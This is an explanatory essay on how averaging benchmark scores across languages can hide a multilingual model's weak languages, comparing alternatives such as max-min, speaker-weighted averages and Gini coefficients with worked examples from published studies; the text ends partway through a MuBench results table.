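*Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2022) begins with invented scores for two methods. Method A scores 76 in Spanish, 79 in Catalan, 74 in Portuguese and 52 in Persian, while method B scores 63, 62, 59 and 74. Method A has the higher average, at 70.25 against 64.5. But Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese are so similar that a method that suits one will probably suit all three. If those three count as one group and Persian as another, method B has the higher average, at 67.7 against 64.2.

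In 2019, Rahimi and colleagues published results on recognising names in Wikipedia text in 41 languages. A method that transfers from several source languages averages 64.5, while one that uses only a small amount of labelled data in the tested language averages 62.1. Transfer has the higher average, but the in-language method does better in all the non-European languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Tamil. Transfer does better only within a cluster of European languages, most of them Germanic, Italic (the branch that includes French and Spanish) or Slavic. Those three groups make up 55% of the sample.

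The likely reason is that transfer works best between similar languages, and a European language has many close relatives in this sample. Script matters too. In-language training did better in Greek, Russian, Macedonian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian, all European languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Transfer did better in Hungarian, which is unrelated to the languages around it but uses the Latin alphabet.

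Some made-up figures show how much the mix of languages can matter. Suppose in-language training leads by 4 points outside the three groups. For transfer to lead by 2.4 points overall, it must lead by about 7.6 points inside them:

$$0.55 \times 7.6 - 0.45 \times 4 \approx 2.4.$$

If the three groups' share of the sample fell from 55% to about a third, the two methods would tie, though neither had changed.

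Pikuliak and Šimko say that they "cherry-picked" this pair of methods because the bias was most obvious there, and that they don't expect as much in most papers. They also call the comparison somewhat unfair. But in the same results, every method that relied on cross-lingual learning did worse outside the three groups than the two methods that didn't. They found a milder case in a study of part-of-speech tagging in 21 languages, 15 of them from the same three groups. A multilingual model beat a simple baseline by 96.6 to 96.4 on average, but the baseline was the best of all 11 methods in the other six languages. Because both studies were hand-picked, they can't show how common the problem is.

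Statistics offers a way to express what related languages are worth as evidence. If the scores in $n$ languages vary equally and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent languages. With 22 related languages and a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative value), $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.9. Real relationships are less uniform. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that treating each family as a block captures only part of the dependence, and uses a family tree of 3,399 languages that also records how much they have changed since they separated.

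All this matters only if someone uses the average to predict how a method will do in other languages. As a description of these 41 languages, 64.5 is correct. Anastasopoulos (2019), in *A note on evaluating multilingual benchmarks*, makes a similar distinction. A plain average may be fine for comparing systems on a task, but it is a poor basis for calling a system universal or language-independent. In a deliberately lopsided example, two systems analyse sentence structure in five Czech test sets, two Polish ones and one in North Sámi, a Uralic language:

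| What counts equally | UDify | UDPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Eight test sets | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Three languages | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Two families | 79.3 | 82.5 |

Real rankings are more stable than this. Anastasopoulos recalculated four rankings from competitions held in 2018 and 2019, first by language and then by family. The winner changed in only one of them, where the top two systems had been 0.04 points apart.

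### Gains that cancel losses

One of those competitions shows how much an average can hide even when the ranking stays the same. Systems had to produce inflected forms of words, and the winner, from Anastasopoulos's own team, averaged 58.8% against 54.3% for a standard transformer. The winner was ahead by 26 points in Slavic languages but behind by 29 in Uralic ones, so the transformer would have been the better choice for a Uralic language. In Murrinh-patha, an Australian language, the winner scored 6% and the transformer 48%.

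An average can also hide losses when a developer adjusts a single model. Hwang and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia text, varying the share of English while keeping the total fixed. The last column gives the Dutch score on tests without fine-tuning; the other columns combine results from tests with and without fine-tuning.

| English share | English | Dutch | Chinese | Three-language average | Dutch without fine-tuning |
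|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 47.06 | 46.61 | 45.03 | 46.23 | 54.99 |
| 50% | 48.15 | 45.89 | 44.50 | 46.18 | 54.77 |
| 60% | 48.40 | 45.59 | 44.22 | 46.07 | 53.80 |
| 70% | 48.41 | 45.53 | 45.06 | 46.33 | 53.79 |
| 80% | 48.51 | 46.59 | 44.42 | 46.51 | 53.72 |
| 90% | 49.21 | 44.89 | 43.85 | 45.98 | 52.24 |

When the mixture changes from equal to 70% English, the average rises by only 0.10 points, but English gains 1.35 points and Dutch loses 1.08. A developer who looked only at the average would think the change had hardly mattered.

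These differences may not all exceed the noise between runs, which Hwang and colleagues could not measure because they ran each mixture only once. The Dutch results in the table give a hint of its size. When the English share rises from 70% to 80% and the Dutch share falls from 15% to 10%, the Dutch score rises by 1.06 points, almost exactly reversing the earlier loss. Yet the score on one of the two sets of tests behind it fell by 0.07 points, and the score on the other rose by only 0.45. No fixed weighting of the two could produce a rise of 1.06, so the combined score is not a reliable measure of how Dutch performance changed.

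The results without fine-tuning are more convincing, because the Dutch score falls at every step. From the equal mixture to 70% English, English gains 1.43 points on these tests, Dutch loses 1.20 and Chinese gains 0.17, so the average rises by 0.13. The gains and losses largely cancel here too, although repeated runs would be needed to confirm the size of the effect.

The differences between the averages are too small to interpret. If scores in each language varied independently between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of half a point, the gap between two three-language averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The best mixture, with 60% Dutch, beat the equal one by 0.44. Every comparison also uses the same single run of the equal mixture, so if that run was unlucky, all the alternatives would look better than they are. Hwang and colleagues therefore present their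 results as descriptive and don't claim that unequal mixtures are generally better.

Some of the noise may come from tests that are too hard for models of this size. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* warns that many multilingual tests give random scores early in pretraining because they are too difficult or badly framed. Hwang and colleagues' average includes HellaSwag, ARC and Belebele, on which the BabyBabelLM models scored close to chance. Adding such tests to an average makes real differences between models look smaller.

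A rising average also doesn't mean that weaker languages are catching up. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with higher overall scores do not necessarily have smaller gaps between languages.

### Languages without a test

An average across languages leaves out any language that nobody has tested, and many languages have barely been tested. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 36% of the languages in them appear in only one dataset. A model's score in such a language depends entirely on one task and the quality of one dataset.

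A model's average score across several languages can differ by several points from its score in a language left out of the average. Ahuja and colleagues measured this by leaving out one language at a time and using mBERT's mean score in the others as the estimate. The typical error was 5.3 points on XNLI and between 6.9 and 7.8 on three other tasks. A statistical model that also used the amount of pretraining text, the similarity between languages and other features reduced the errors to between 3.1 and 4.7 points. Languages with no test usually have less text than the ones in this experiment, so the errors for them could well be larger.

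In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated four tests into 198 languages to cover more languages than existing tests did. They then ran XLM-R and two instruction-following models, BLOOMz and AYA-101, on the translated tests. Among languages with plenty of pretraining data, the ones usually tested were representative of the wider set. On XNLI, XLM-R averaged 82.2% in the usual high-data languages and 81.5% in the wider set of them.

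The results were less reassuring for low-resource languages, which the team defined separately for each model as languages that made up some of its pretraining data, but less than 0.1%. Each cell below gives two averages on machine-translated questions, first over the low-resource languages in the original test and then over the wider set. In XStoryCloze, the model picks the more plausible ending to a short story.

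| Task | XLM-R | BLOOMz | AYA-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 74.4 / 71.9 | 70.9 / 68.3 | 73.5 / 75.5 |
| XCOPA | 66.4 / 61.7 | 63.0 / 54.3 | 82.8 / 79.8 |
| XStoryCloze | 74.1 / 69.9 | 79.4 / 64.5 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

Choenni and colleagues conclude that existing samples overstate performance in low-resource languages by up to 8.7 points, which is BLOOMz's gap on XCOPA, but their table shows a larger gap of 14.9 points on XStoryCloze. The published version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025), gives the maximum as 4 points in its introduction and 8.7 in its conclusion. For AYA-101, however, the existing samples understate performance on two of the three tasks.

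BLOOMz's large gaps arise because the original tests seem to include only one low-resource language, Swahili. BLOOMz's low-resource averages in those tests match its Swahili scores on all three tasks. The 8.7-point gap is therefore the difference between its Swahili score and its average over 21 low-resource languages. Swahili is unusually well served for a language with so little data, so a benchmark that uses it to represent all such languages will make a model look better than it is.

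Some of the lower scores in the wider set may come from bad translations. On an automatic measure of overlap with human translations, the translation system scored 52.5 for languages with the most data in XLM-R's pretraining and 46.1 for those with the least. Accuracy on machine and human translations differed by only 2.6 points on average, but the team could compare them only in languages that already had a human-translated test, and machines tend to translate those languages best.

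### Choosing languages to represent the rest

Nobody can build good tests in thousands of languages, so researchers test a sample. They often call it "typologically diverse", meaning that the languages differ in features such as word order. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, found 110 papers that make this claim but no agreed standard for it. The median paper used 11 languages, and one used only English, French and Spanish. English, German, Russian and Finnish were the most common choices, and no language from the Americas appeared in more than 10 papers.

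Choosing languages because data exist for them is called convenience sampling. Linguists have two more careful approaches. Probability sampling aims for languages that are as independent of one another as possible. Variety sampling aims to capture as many kinds of language as possible, including rare ones.

Language family is an imperfect guide to grammar, although choosing languages from different families is the usual shortcut to a diverse sample. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) used a database of 195 grammatical features and found that for 32% of languages, the grammatically closest language belongs to another family. Families also range in size from one language (Basque) to more than 1,000 (Niger-Congo).

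They propose measuring the distance $d(\ell,\ell')$ between two languages by how many features differ, with an adjustment for missing data. A program starts with the language farthest from all the others, adds the one farthest from that, and then adds languages one at a time to the sample $S$. For variety sampling it picks the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen, and for probability sampling the one whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away:

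$$\ell_{\text{variety}}=\arg\max_{\ell\notin S}\sum_{\ell'\in S}d(\ell,\ell'), \qquad \ell_{\text{probability}}=\arg\max_{\ell\notin S}\,\min_{\ell'\in S}d(\ell,\ell').$$

To see how much the choice matters, the team used a test that asks for the topic of Bible verses, which exists in 1,506 of the languages in their database. They compared samples of 20 languages with the full set:

| Languages | mBERT | XLM-R |
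|---|---|---|
| The 20 most used in papers claiming diversity | 39.7 | 59.7 |
| 20 from randomly chosen families | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| 20 from randomly chosen genera (smaller groups within families) | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 20 by variety sampling | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| 20 by probability sampling | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| All 1,506 | 13.7 | 10.1 |

XLM-R looks about six times as good on the usual 20 languages as it does on the full set. Most of this difference probably has little to do with grammar. XLM-R was trained on 100 languages, so it had never seen most of the 1,506 in the test. Random guessing among the six topics would be right 17% of the time. Sampling by genus came as close to the full average as the new methods did, at least when averaged over ten draws. On this test, avoiding convenience sampling mattered far more than measuring grammatical distance.

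The two distance-based samples give results of 5.9 and 13.6 for XLM-R. Ploeger and colleagues recommend variety sampling for a worst-case estimate and probability sampling when the languages should be independent. Both results are valid, so a benchmark's designers have to decide which one they want to measure.

Reweighting an existing sample doesn't avoid the choice. In their study of diversity claims, Ploeger and colleagues grouped XTREME-R's languages by whether they add grammatical endings or prefixes, and gave each group equal weight. This lowered XLM-R's average on Tatoeba, the sentence-matching task, from 77.3 to 64.9. Much of the drop comes from one weakly prefixing language with a score of 31.3, whose weight rose from 1/41 to 1/6. On some other tasks the average hardly moved, and for mT5 on TyDiQA-GoldP it rose by 1.8 points. Reweighting also can't make up for the absence of strongly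 prefixing languages from XTREME-R.

Averaging by language family involves similar decisions. Pikuliak and Šimko point out that someone has to decide whether Indo-European counts as one group or several, and that a family average can hide differences within the family.

A sample of languages might represent more than grammar. The distance method picks Tariana, from a remote part of north-western Brazil, as the best addition to XCOPA, but its developers don't argue that every benchmark should include Tariana, and they want speakers' needs to count as well. Those needs can favour widely spoken languages instead. By the counts behind the six resource classes, the seven languages in the top class are 0.3% of all languages but have a third of the speakers. A model's average over languages would therefore be very different from its average over people.

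Averages from benchmarks that cover different languages are also hard to compare. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) lists the choice of languages among the factors that confound reported scores, along with differences in training and testing.

### The case for a headline average

Averaging reduces noise. If the scores in nine languages have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 1 point. The benefit is smaller on translated tests, where the errors are not independent. Even so, a difference between two models that is too small to detect in any single language may be detectable in the average.

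An average is also much easier to read. Rahimi and colleagues compare 14 methods in 41 languages, which gives 574 scores. Few readers could rank the methods from such a table, and someone could make a case for almost any method by picking out individual languages. A rule for combining the scores, fixed in advance, prevents this kind of selection.

How much an average hides depends on whether models differ in the same way across languages. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variation in scores. In that case, an average preserves most of the difference between models. But the models ranged from about 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters. A group of more similar models would probably differ less overall,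 and language would then account for a larger share of the variation.

On reasoning tests, the largest share of the variation, 46.3%, came from particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single reasoning score is misleading and recommend a separate score for each benchmark. Their result is a stronger argument against averaging over reasoning tasks than against averaging over languages.

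The models also largely agreed on which languages were hard. The median agreement across benchmarks was about 0.75, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings of the languages). This makes it less likely that a model with a good average has failed in a language that its competitors handle well, but it doesn't help speakers of languages that all the models handle badly. Across both kinds of test, the mean score was 0.70 for languages in the highest resource class and 0.42 for those in class 1, the lowest in the study.

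A single score also gives developers a shared target. XTREME's drew entries from Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba, which might have been harder to attract with a table of several hundred scores and no winner. But it also encourages developers to work on whatever raises the score most easily, which on XTREME was retrieval rather than performance in Yoruba.

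## What could replace the plain average?

Any rule for ranking multilingual models determines how much a gain in one language counts against a loss in another. A plain average gives a point the same weight in every language. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, compare the choice to dividing a benefit among people, a problem economists and philosophers have long studied. Languages take the place of people, and the model's score in each language is that language's benefit.

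In Choudhury and Deshpande's example, a researcher tests models A and B in XNLI's 15 languages. A does better in ten, B does better in three, and they tie in two. B may still have the higher average if it wins its three by large margins. In the papers that Choudhury and Deshpande discuss, researchers usually choose the model with the higher average in such cases, without saying why.

### Dominance, weights and the weakest language

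We can rank two models without weighing languages against each other if one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high in every language and higher in at least one. XLM-R dominates mBERT on XNLI, for instance, because it scores higher in all 15 languages. Even a small deficit in one language rules out dominance. On BUCC, XLM-R averages 66.0 and MMTE, an encoder taken from one of Google's translation systems, averages 59.8, but neither dominates because MMTE is 0.4 points ahead in German.

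Most comparisons therefore need weights. If $s_\ell$ is a model's score in language $\ell$, its weighted average is

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell s_\ell, \qquad w_\ell \ge 0, \quad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 1.$$

Equal weights give the plain average. Unless one of two models dominates the other, each can win under some weights, since it is enough to put all the weight on a language in which it leads. Choudhury and Deshpande came across no paper that used a weighted average, presumably because weights are hard to justify. (XTREME's composite does weight languages unequally, but only as a side effect of which datasets existed.)

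They prefer the max-min rule, which ranks models by their lowest score, $\min_\ell s_\ell$. They take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. If two models have the same lowest score, the lexicographic version compares their second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Max-min does not require equal scores. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) defines a linguistically fair model as one with exactly the same loss in every language. It credits the idea to Choudhury and Deshpande, who call equality a long-term goal but argue against insisting on it, because it could force a developer to pick a model that is worse overall. Rust and Søgaard also point out that a model giving random answers would meet their definition.

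Choudhury and Deshpande derive max-min from a few conditions. The derivation depends most on the condition that, if two models differ in only two languages and one model's pair of scores lies between the other's, the model with the closer scores is better. By this standard, scores of 51 and 52 are better than scores of 50 and 90, although one language's score is 38 points lower and the other's is only one point higher. Anyone who finds that unreasonable has a good reason to reject the derivation.

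Max-min can also be justified without appealing to fairness. Suppose a developer doesn't know which languages people will use the model in and wants to guard against the worst case. A model's weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on its weakest language, because weight anywhere else would raise the average. The safest choice is therefore the model whose weakest language is strongest. This makes max-min equivalent to scoring each model by its weighted average under the weights least favourable to it.

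The opponent's choice of weights can also be limited. If no language may receive more than half the weight, for example, the worst case is the mean of the two lowest scores. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest using knowledge of the application to set such limits, which would give a compromise between max-min and the average.

### XTREME by its lowest scores

XLM-R has the highest average of XTREME's four baseline models on all nine tasks, and Choudhury and Deshpande find that it dominates the others on five. Under max-min, however, MMTE wins three tasks:

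| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, lowest | MMTE, average | MMTE, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| NER | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP (F1) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

(Another version of XTREME's results puts the two POS averages at 73.8 and 73.5, which leaves the order unchanged.)

In part-of-speech tagging, XLM-R scores lowest on Japanese and MMTE scores lowest on Thai. In named-entity recognition, all four models score lowest on Thai, with scores from 0.3 to 3.9. Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, and both tasks require labels for separate words, so the low scores may come from how the text is divided. Hu and colleagues mention tokenization as a possible cause of weak results in some language families but do not test it.

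Related experiments show that missing spaces can greatly lower a model's scores. According to *M2QA* (2024), XLM-R learns from English question answering that answers begin and end at spaces, so in Chinese text without spaces it tends to return the whole passage or no answer. Adding spaces between words raised its F1 by 24.9 points on creative writing and 17.7 on product reviews, but lowered it by 7.1 on news texts that already had some spaces. *Punctuation Restoration for Singaporean Spoken Languages* (2022) reports a 17.2% improvement in F1 on Mandarin when a program first split the text into words instead of leaving this to XLM-R's tokenizer.

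XLM-R's other scores also suggest that it isn't weak in these languages generally. It labels 77.4% of Thai sentence pairs correctly on XNLI, and it has the best Japanese score of the four models on PAWS-X (78.7%). A model that couldn't process Thai or Japanese would do much worse. So the 1.3 on Thai names probably reflects the test, or how the model's tokens fit it, more than XLM-R's ability in Thai.

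Word division doesn't explain everything, though. Without Japanese, Chinese and Thai, XLM-R's lowest tagging score would be 24.6, for Yoruba, which is written with spaces between words. MMTE's lowest would be 51.9, so MMTE would still rank above XLM-R.

The choice is much less stable for named entities. MMTE wins because it scores 3.9 in Thai and mBERT scores 3.6, even though MMTE has the lowest average of the four. Without Thai, mBERT wins by 29.0 to 28.9. If we also drop Japanese, Chinese and Yoruba, XLM-R wins by almost 16 points. One unreliable test can decide a max-min ranking, whereas it has a weight of only 2.5% in an average over 40 languages. The lowest of 40 scores is also likely to be low partly by chance, and adding more languages can lower it but never raise it.

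Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and to consider how reliable each test is. But excluding a language because its scores are low would defeat the purpose of max-min. To justify excluding it, the tester needs independent evidence that the test is faulty, such as a check of the labels by speakers of the language.

The max-min rule can also change which training data look best. XGLUE compared source languages for natural language inference by average score and named Spanish, Greek and Turkish as the best. Swahili comes first under max-min, probably because training on Swahili examples raises the Swahili score, which is usually the lowest.

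### Weighting languages by their speakers

Max-min and the plain average both treat a language as the unit that matters, whether it has ten thousand speakers or a billion. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a family of averages that can also take account of speakers. They first divide a model's score in each language by the best possible score, which gives a utility $u_\ell$ between 0 and 1. With $n_\ell$ as the number of speakers, the overall score is

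$$M_\tau = \frac{\sum_\ell n_\ell^{\tau} u_\ell}{\sum_\ell n_\ell^{\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 0$ every language counts equally, while at $\tau = 1$ each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers. Values in between are a compromise, so at $\tau = 0.5$ a language with 100 times as many speakers as another counts ten times as much.

The choice of $\tau$ changes which languages developers should work on first. Blasi and colleagues estimate that a high value favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, a middle value favours widely spoken but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and a low value favours languages of small communities, such as North Sámi and Warlpiri.

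Weighting by speakers can also change which model scores higher. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, compared XLM-R with the smaller version of MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages. In question answering, MuRIL had the higher plain average (76.1 against 75.7), but XLM-R had the higher speaker-weighted score (56.6% against 53.8%), so XLM-R's advantage was in the languages with more speakers.

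Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, found a similar reversal among methods for getting a model to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. In one method, the model criticises its own answer in English, whatever the language of the question. Another method is based on sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. The English criticism scored higher than the sampling method when languages were weighted by number of speakers (0.604 against 0.597), but lower when languages counted equally (0.565 against 0.592).

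Weighting languages by their number of speakers treats everyone who speaks a language as benefiting equally, which is not always true. For spoken questions in Swahili, Blasi and colleagues found about 10% less utility for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

Untested languages are a larger difficulty. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to 6,671 languages and gives a language without a test a utility of zero. For named-entity recognition, $M_1$ is 0.449 and $M_0$ is only 0.0067. Nearly all of this gap comes from which languages have tests, rather than from the systems doing better in large languages than in small ones. Only 60 languages had tests, which is 0.9% of the total, but they cover 59% of the world's people. Dividing $M_1$ by 59% and $M_0$ by 0.9% gives about 0.75 in both cases.

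GlobalBench ranks submissions by how much they raise a weighted score of this kind, so a submission can rank high by adding a test in a new language, even if no system has improved. Song and colleagues intend this to reward people who build datasets. To tell whether models are getting better, a reader has to separate the gains due to better systems from those due to new datasets.

### Measuring inequality

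None of these averages measures how unevenly a model performs. For that, Khanuja and colleagues borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, and GlobalBench later adopted it. It is based on the difference in utility between every two of the $n$ languages, relative to their total utility:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|u_i-u_j|}{2n\sum_{i}u_i}.$$

$G$ is 0 if all languages have the same score, and close to 1 if only one language out of many scores above zero. Doubling every score leaves $G$ unchanged. Adding the same amount to every score lowers $G$, because the differences become smaller relative to the total.

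The Gini coefficient can't rank models by itself, since a model that scores 10% in every language has a perfect 0. It also depends heavily on how researchers treat untested languages. Suppose $k$ of $n$ languages have tests, the others count as zero, and $g$ is the coefficient among the tested languages alone. Then

$$G = 1 - \frac{k}{n}(1-g).$$

Khanuja and colleagues studied 23 languages used in India but had inference tests in only three of them (English, Hindi and Urdu). Even a model with identical scores in all three would have a coefficient of $1 - 3/23 \approx 0.87$. The models in their main comparison all scored 0.88. The researchers take this as a sign that no model has reduced the disparity between languages, but with tests in so few languages, the coefficient could hardly have been lower. In GlobalBench, the coefficient for named entities is 0.992, and coverage alone accounts for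 0.991. Feng and colleagues count only languages with tests, so their coefficients, which are between 0.03 and 0.06, are not comparable with the other two sets.

### Families, guessing and ranks

Some proposals keep the average but change what goes into it. An average by language family, for example, weights every family equally. Of the 40 languages in XTREME's named-entity test, 16 are Indo-European. Giving the test's 12 families and two isolates equal weight lowers XLM-R's average from 65.4 to 56.5 and its lead over mBERT from 3.2 points to 1.8. But Thai is the only member of its family in XTREME, so the weight of its doubtful test rises from 2.5% to 7.1%.

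Another adjustment removes the points that a model would get by guessing. If guessing gives a score of $c$, the rescaled score is

$$s' = \frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. On XNLI, where $c$ is one third, mBERT's 80.8% in English becomes 71% and its 49.7% in Swahili becomes 25%. Before rescaling, the Swahili score is 62% of the English one; afterwards it is 34%. Scores below chance become negative, and then the Gini coefficient no longer makes sense.

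Rescaling scores to account for guessing can't change a ranking by average or by max-min when guessing gives the same score in every language. Rescaling matters when languages have different tests. Foroutan and colleagues used ten benchmarks that cover different sets of languages, so they calculated a separate chance level for each language, which they show beside the scores without rescaling them.

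The tester can avoid judging how large a difference is by ranking the models within each language and averaging the ranks. With only two models, the tester can count how many languages each has won. On XTREME's named-entity task, XLM-R beats mBERT in 30 languages and loses in 10. The disadvantage is that a lead of 0.2 points in Italian counts as much as one of 19.5 in Urdu.

### Two models and four languages

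An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It uses Khanuja and colleagues' speaker counts for India, but the scores are made up. The Santali test has two possible answers to each question, while the other tests have four.

| Language | Family | Speakers (millions) | Chance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-European | 691.6 | 25% | 84 | 78 |
| Marathi | Indo-European | 99.1 | 25% | 80 | 72 |
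| Tamil | Dravidian | 76.6 | 25% | 71 | 70 |
| Santali | Austroasiatic | 7.7 | 50% | 52 | 64 |

Neither model dominates, because A leads in three languages and B in Santali. The other rules give these results:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average ($\tau = 0$) | 71.75 | 71.0 | A |
| Average weighted by speakers, $\tau = 0.4$ | 77.9 | 73.9 | A |
| Average weighted by speakers, $\tau = 1$ | 82.1 | 76.5 | A |
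| Languages won | 3 | 1 | A |
| Average by family | 68.3 | 69.7 | B |
| Average after rescaling for chance | 54.3 | 55.3 | B |
| Max-min | 52 | 64 | B |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | 0.091 | 0.039 | B |

B also wins under the lexicographic rule, because the two models' lowest scores differ. If both had scored 64 in Santali, their Tamil scores would have decided the result, and A would have won by 71 to 70.

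Model A wins by a wide margin when languages are weighted by speakers, because 79% of the speakers in the table speak Hindi and fewer than 1% speak Santali. B wins when language families are weighted equally, because Hindi and Marathi then share one family's weight. Rescaling also favours B, because A's 52% in Santali is only two points above guessing, and each point on a two-answer test covers more of the distance between guessing and a perfect score than a point on a test with more answers.

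The rules also depend on different assumptions about the tests. An average is meaningful only if a one-point difference is worth the same in every language, but the tests need not be equally hard. Suppose an easier Santali test raised both models' scores by 20 points. A would still lead by 0.75 on the plain average, but under max-min the winner would change from B to A, by 71 to 70, because Tamil would now be the weakest language for both. Max-min requires the levels to be comparable, so that 64 in Santali is worse than 70 in Tamil. This is often the less plausible assumption, for the same reasons that scores in two languages are hard to compare.

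Unlike max-min, the average depends on the scale of the scores. Choudhury and Deshpande mention the geometric mean as another way to combine scores. It is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, and it makes B the winner, 70.8 to 70.6. Max-min gives the same winner on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the scores. The Gini coefficient requires a stronger assumption than the average or max-min, that ratios between scores are meaningful. Rescaling for chance raises A's coefficient from 0.09 to 0.27, although its answers are the same.

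Pareto dominance requires only a correct order of the two models within each language, so neither score differences nor score levels have to be comparable across languages. However, it often cannot rank the two models, as here. Counting wins uses the same information but always produces a winner or a tie, because it assumes that every win is worth the same. With more than two models, average ranks also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose three more models each scored between 52 and 64 in Santali and below both A and B in the other languages. A's average rank would then be 2 and B's 1.75, so B would overtake A even though neither model's scores had changed.

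Choudhury and Deshpande recommend that researchers state which principle they follow, and that leaderboards rank models by more than one. Someone who favours the average should first check for a model that dominates the others, then compare averages, and use max-min to decide between models whose averages are very close. If averages 0.75 points apart count as very close, model B wins under this procedure too.

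## Do published scores for today's models show their weak languages?

Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 in 42 languages in 2026 and published one average score for all of them. The average doesn't show which languages the model handles badly. Independent tests give more detail, but the results described here are for older models.

### Averages from a developer

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports results on two multilingual tests, Global MMLU and MILU. Global MMLU, the set of translated exam questions that Singh and colleagues examined for cultural content, covers languages ranging from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

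| Model | Global MMLU, average of 42 languages | MILU, average of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 89.3% |

The system card acknowledges that "output quality varies by language" but gives no score for any single one. An average of 94.0% fits very different patterns. Fable 5.1 might score 94% in every language, or 96% in 36 languages and 82% in the other six:

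$$\frac{36 \times 96 + 6 \times 82}{42} = 94.0.$$

In the second case, speakers of the six weaker languages would get wrong answers four and a half times as often as everyone else.

Scores in some languages could also have fallen despite the 0.4-point improvement over Fable 5. Some of that improvement may be noise, because Anthropic ran Global MMLU only once per model, but ran MILU five times.

Anthropic has published scores by language for earlier models. In October 2025, its documentation page *multilingual support* had a table for models up to Claude 4, with each language's score given as a percentage of the English score. Such a table shows which languages are weakest for a given model, but it is less useful for tracking progress because each figure also depends on the English score. If a model's English score rises from 80% to 90% and its Swahili score from 76% to 81%, the Swahili figure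 in the table falls from 95% to 90%, even though the model has improved in Swahili.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares it with other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 14 tests of coding, science, office work and similar skills. None of the 14 is a multilingual benchmark. The page refers to a separate system card for details, so it shows which results Anthropic chose to advertise but may not include everything the company measured.

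Averages can also hide differences in safety between languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with seven main safety findings, none of which compares languages. In one set of tests, the model withstood 99.79% of attempts to mislead it with instructions planted in material it was reading. This overall rate doesn't show whether the model is easier to mislead in some languages than in others.

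### Gaps to English in MuBench

Outsiders can measure weak languages if they have a suitable test. In *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 12 widely used tests into 61 languages, which they chose by number of native speakers. More than 60% of the world's people speak one of these as their first language. GPT-4o then translated each item back into English and rated how well the meaning had survived, and the team redid the items with low ratings. GPT-4o also checked for stray English and for questions that don't suit another culture. If an item failed in one language, the team dropped it from all 61, so every language has the same questions. About 3.9 million items remain.

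People rated 2,000 items in each of 15 languages, and the average rating for preserving the meaning was between 4.1 and 5.0 out of 5. The languages include French, Thai and Tagalog but none native to Africa. Translation errors are most likely in languages with little text, and people largely didn't check those. A low MuBench score in such a language could therefore come from errors in GPT-4o's translation as well as from the tested model's weakness in the language.

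Han and colleagues report each model's average score and the gap between that average and its English score in their main results. The table shows some of the scores on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text and guessing gives 25%. The English scores are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | English | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 55.0 | 28.8 |
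| Gemma 3 27B | 80.4 | 66.1 | 14.3 |
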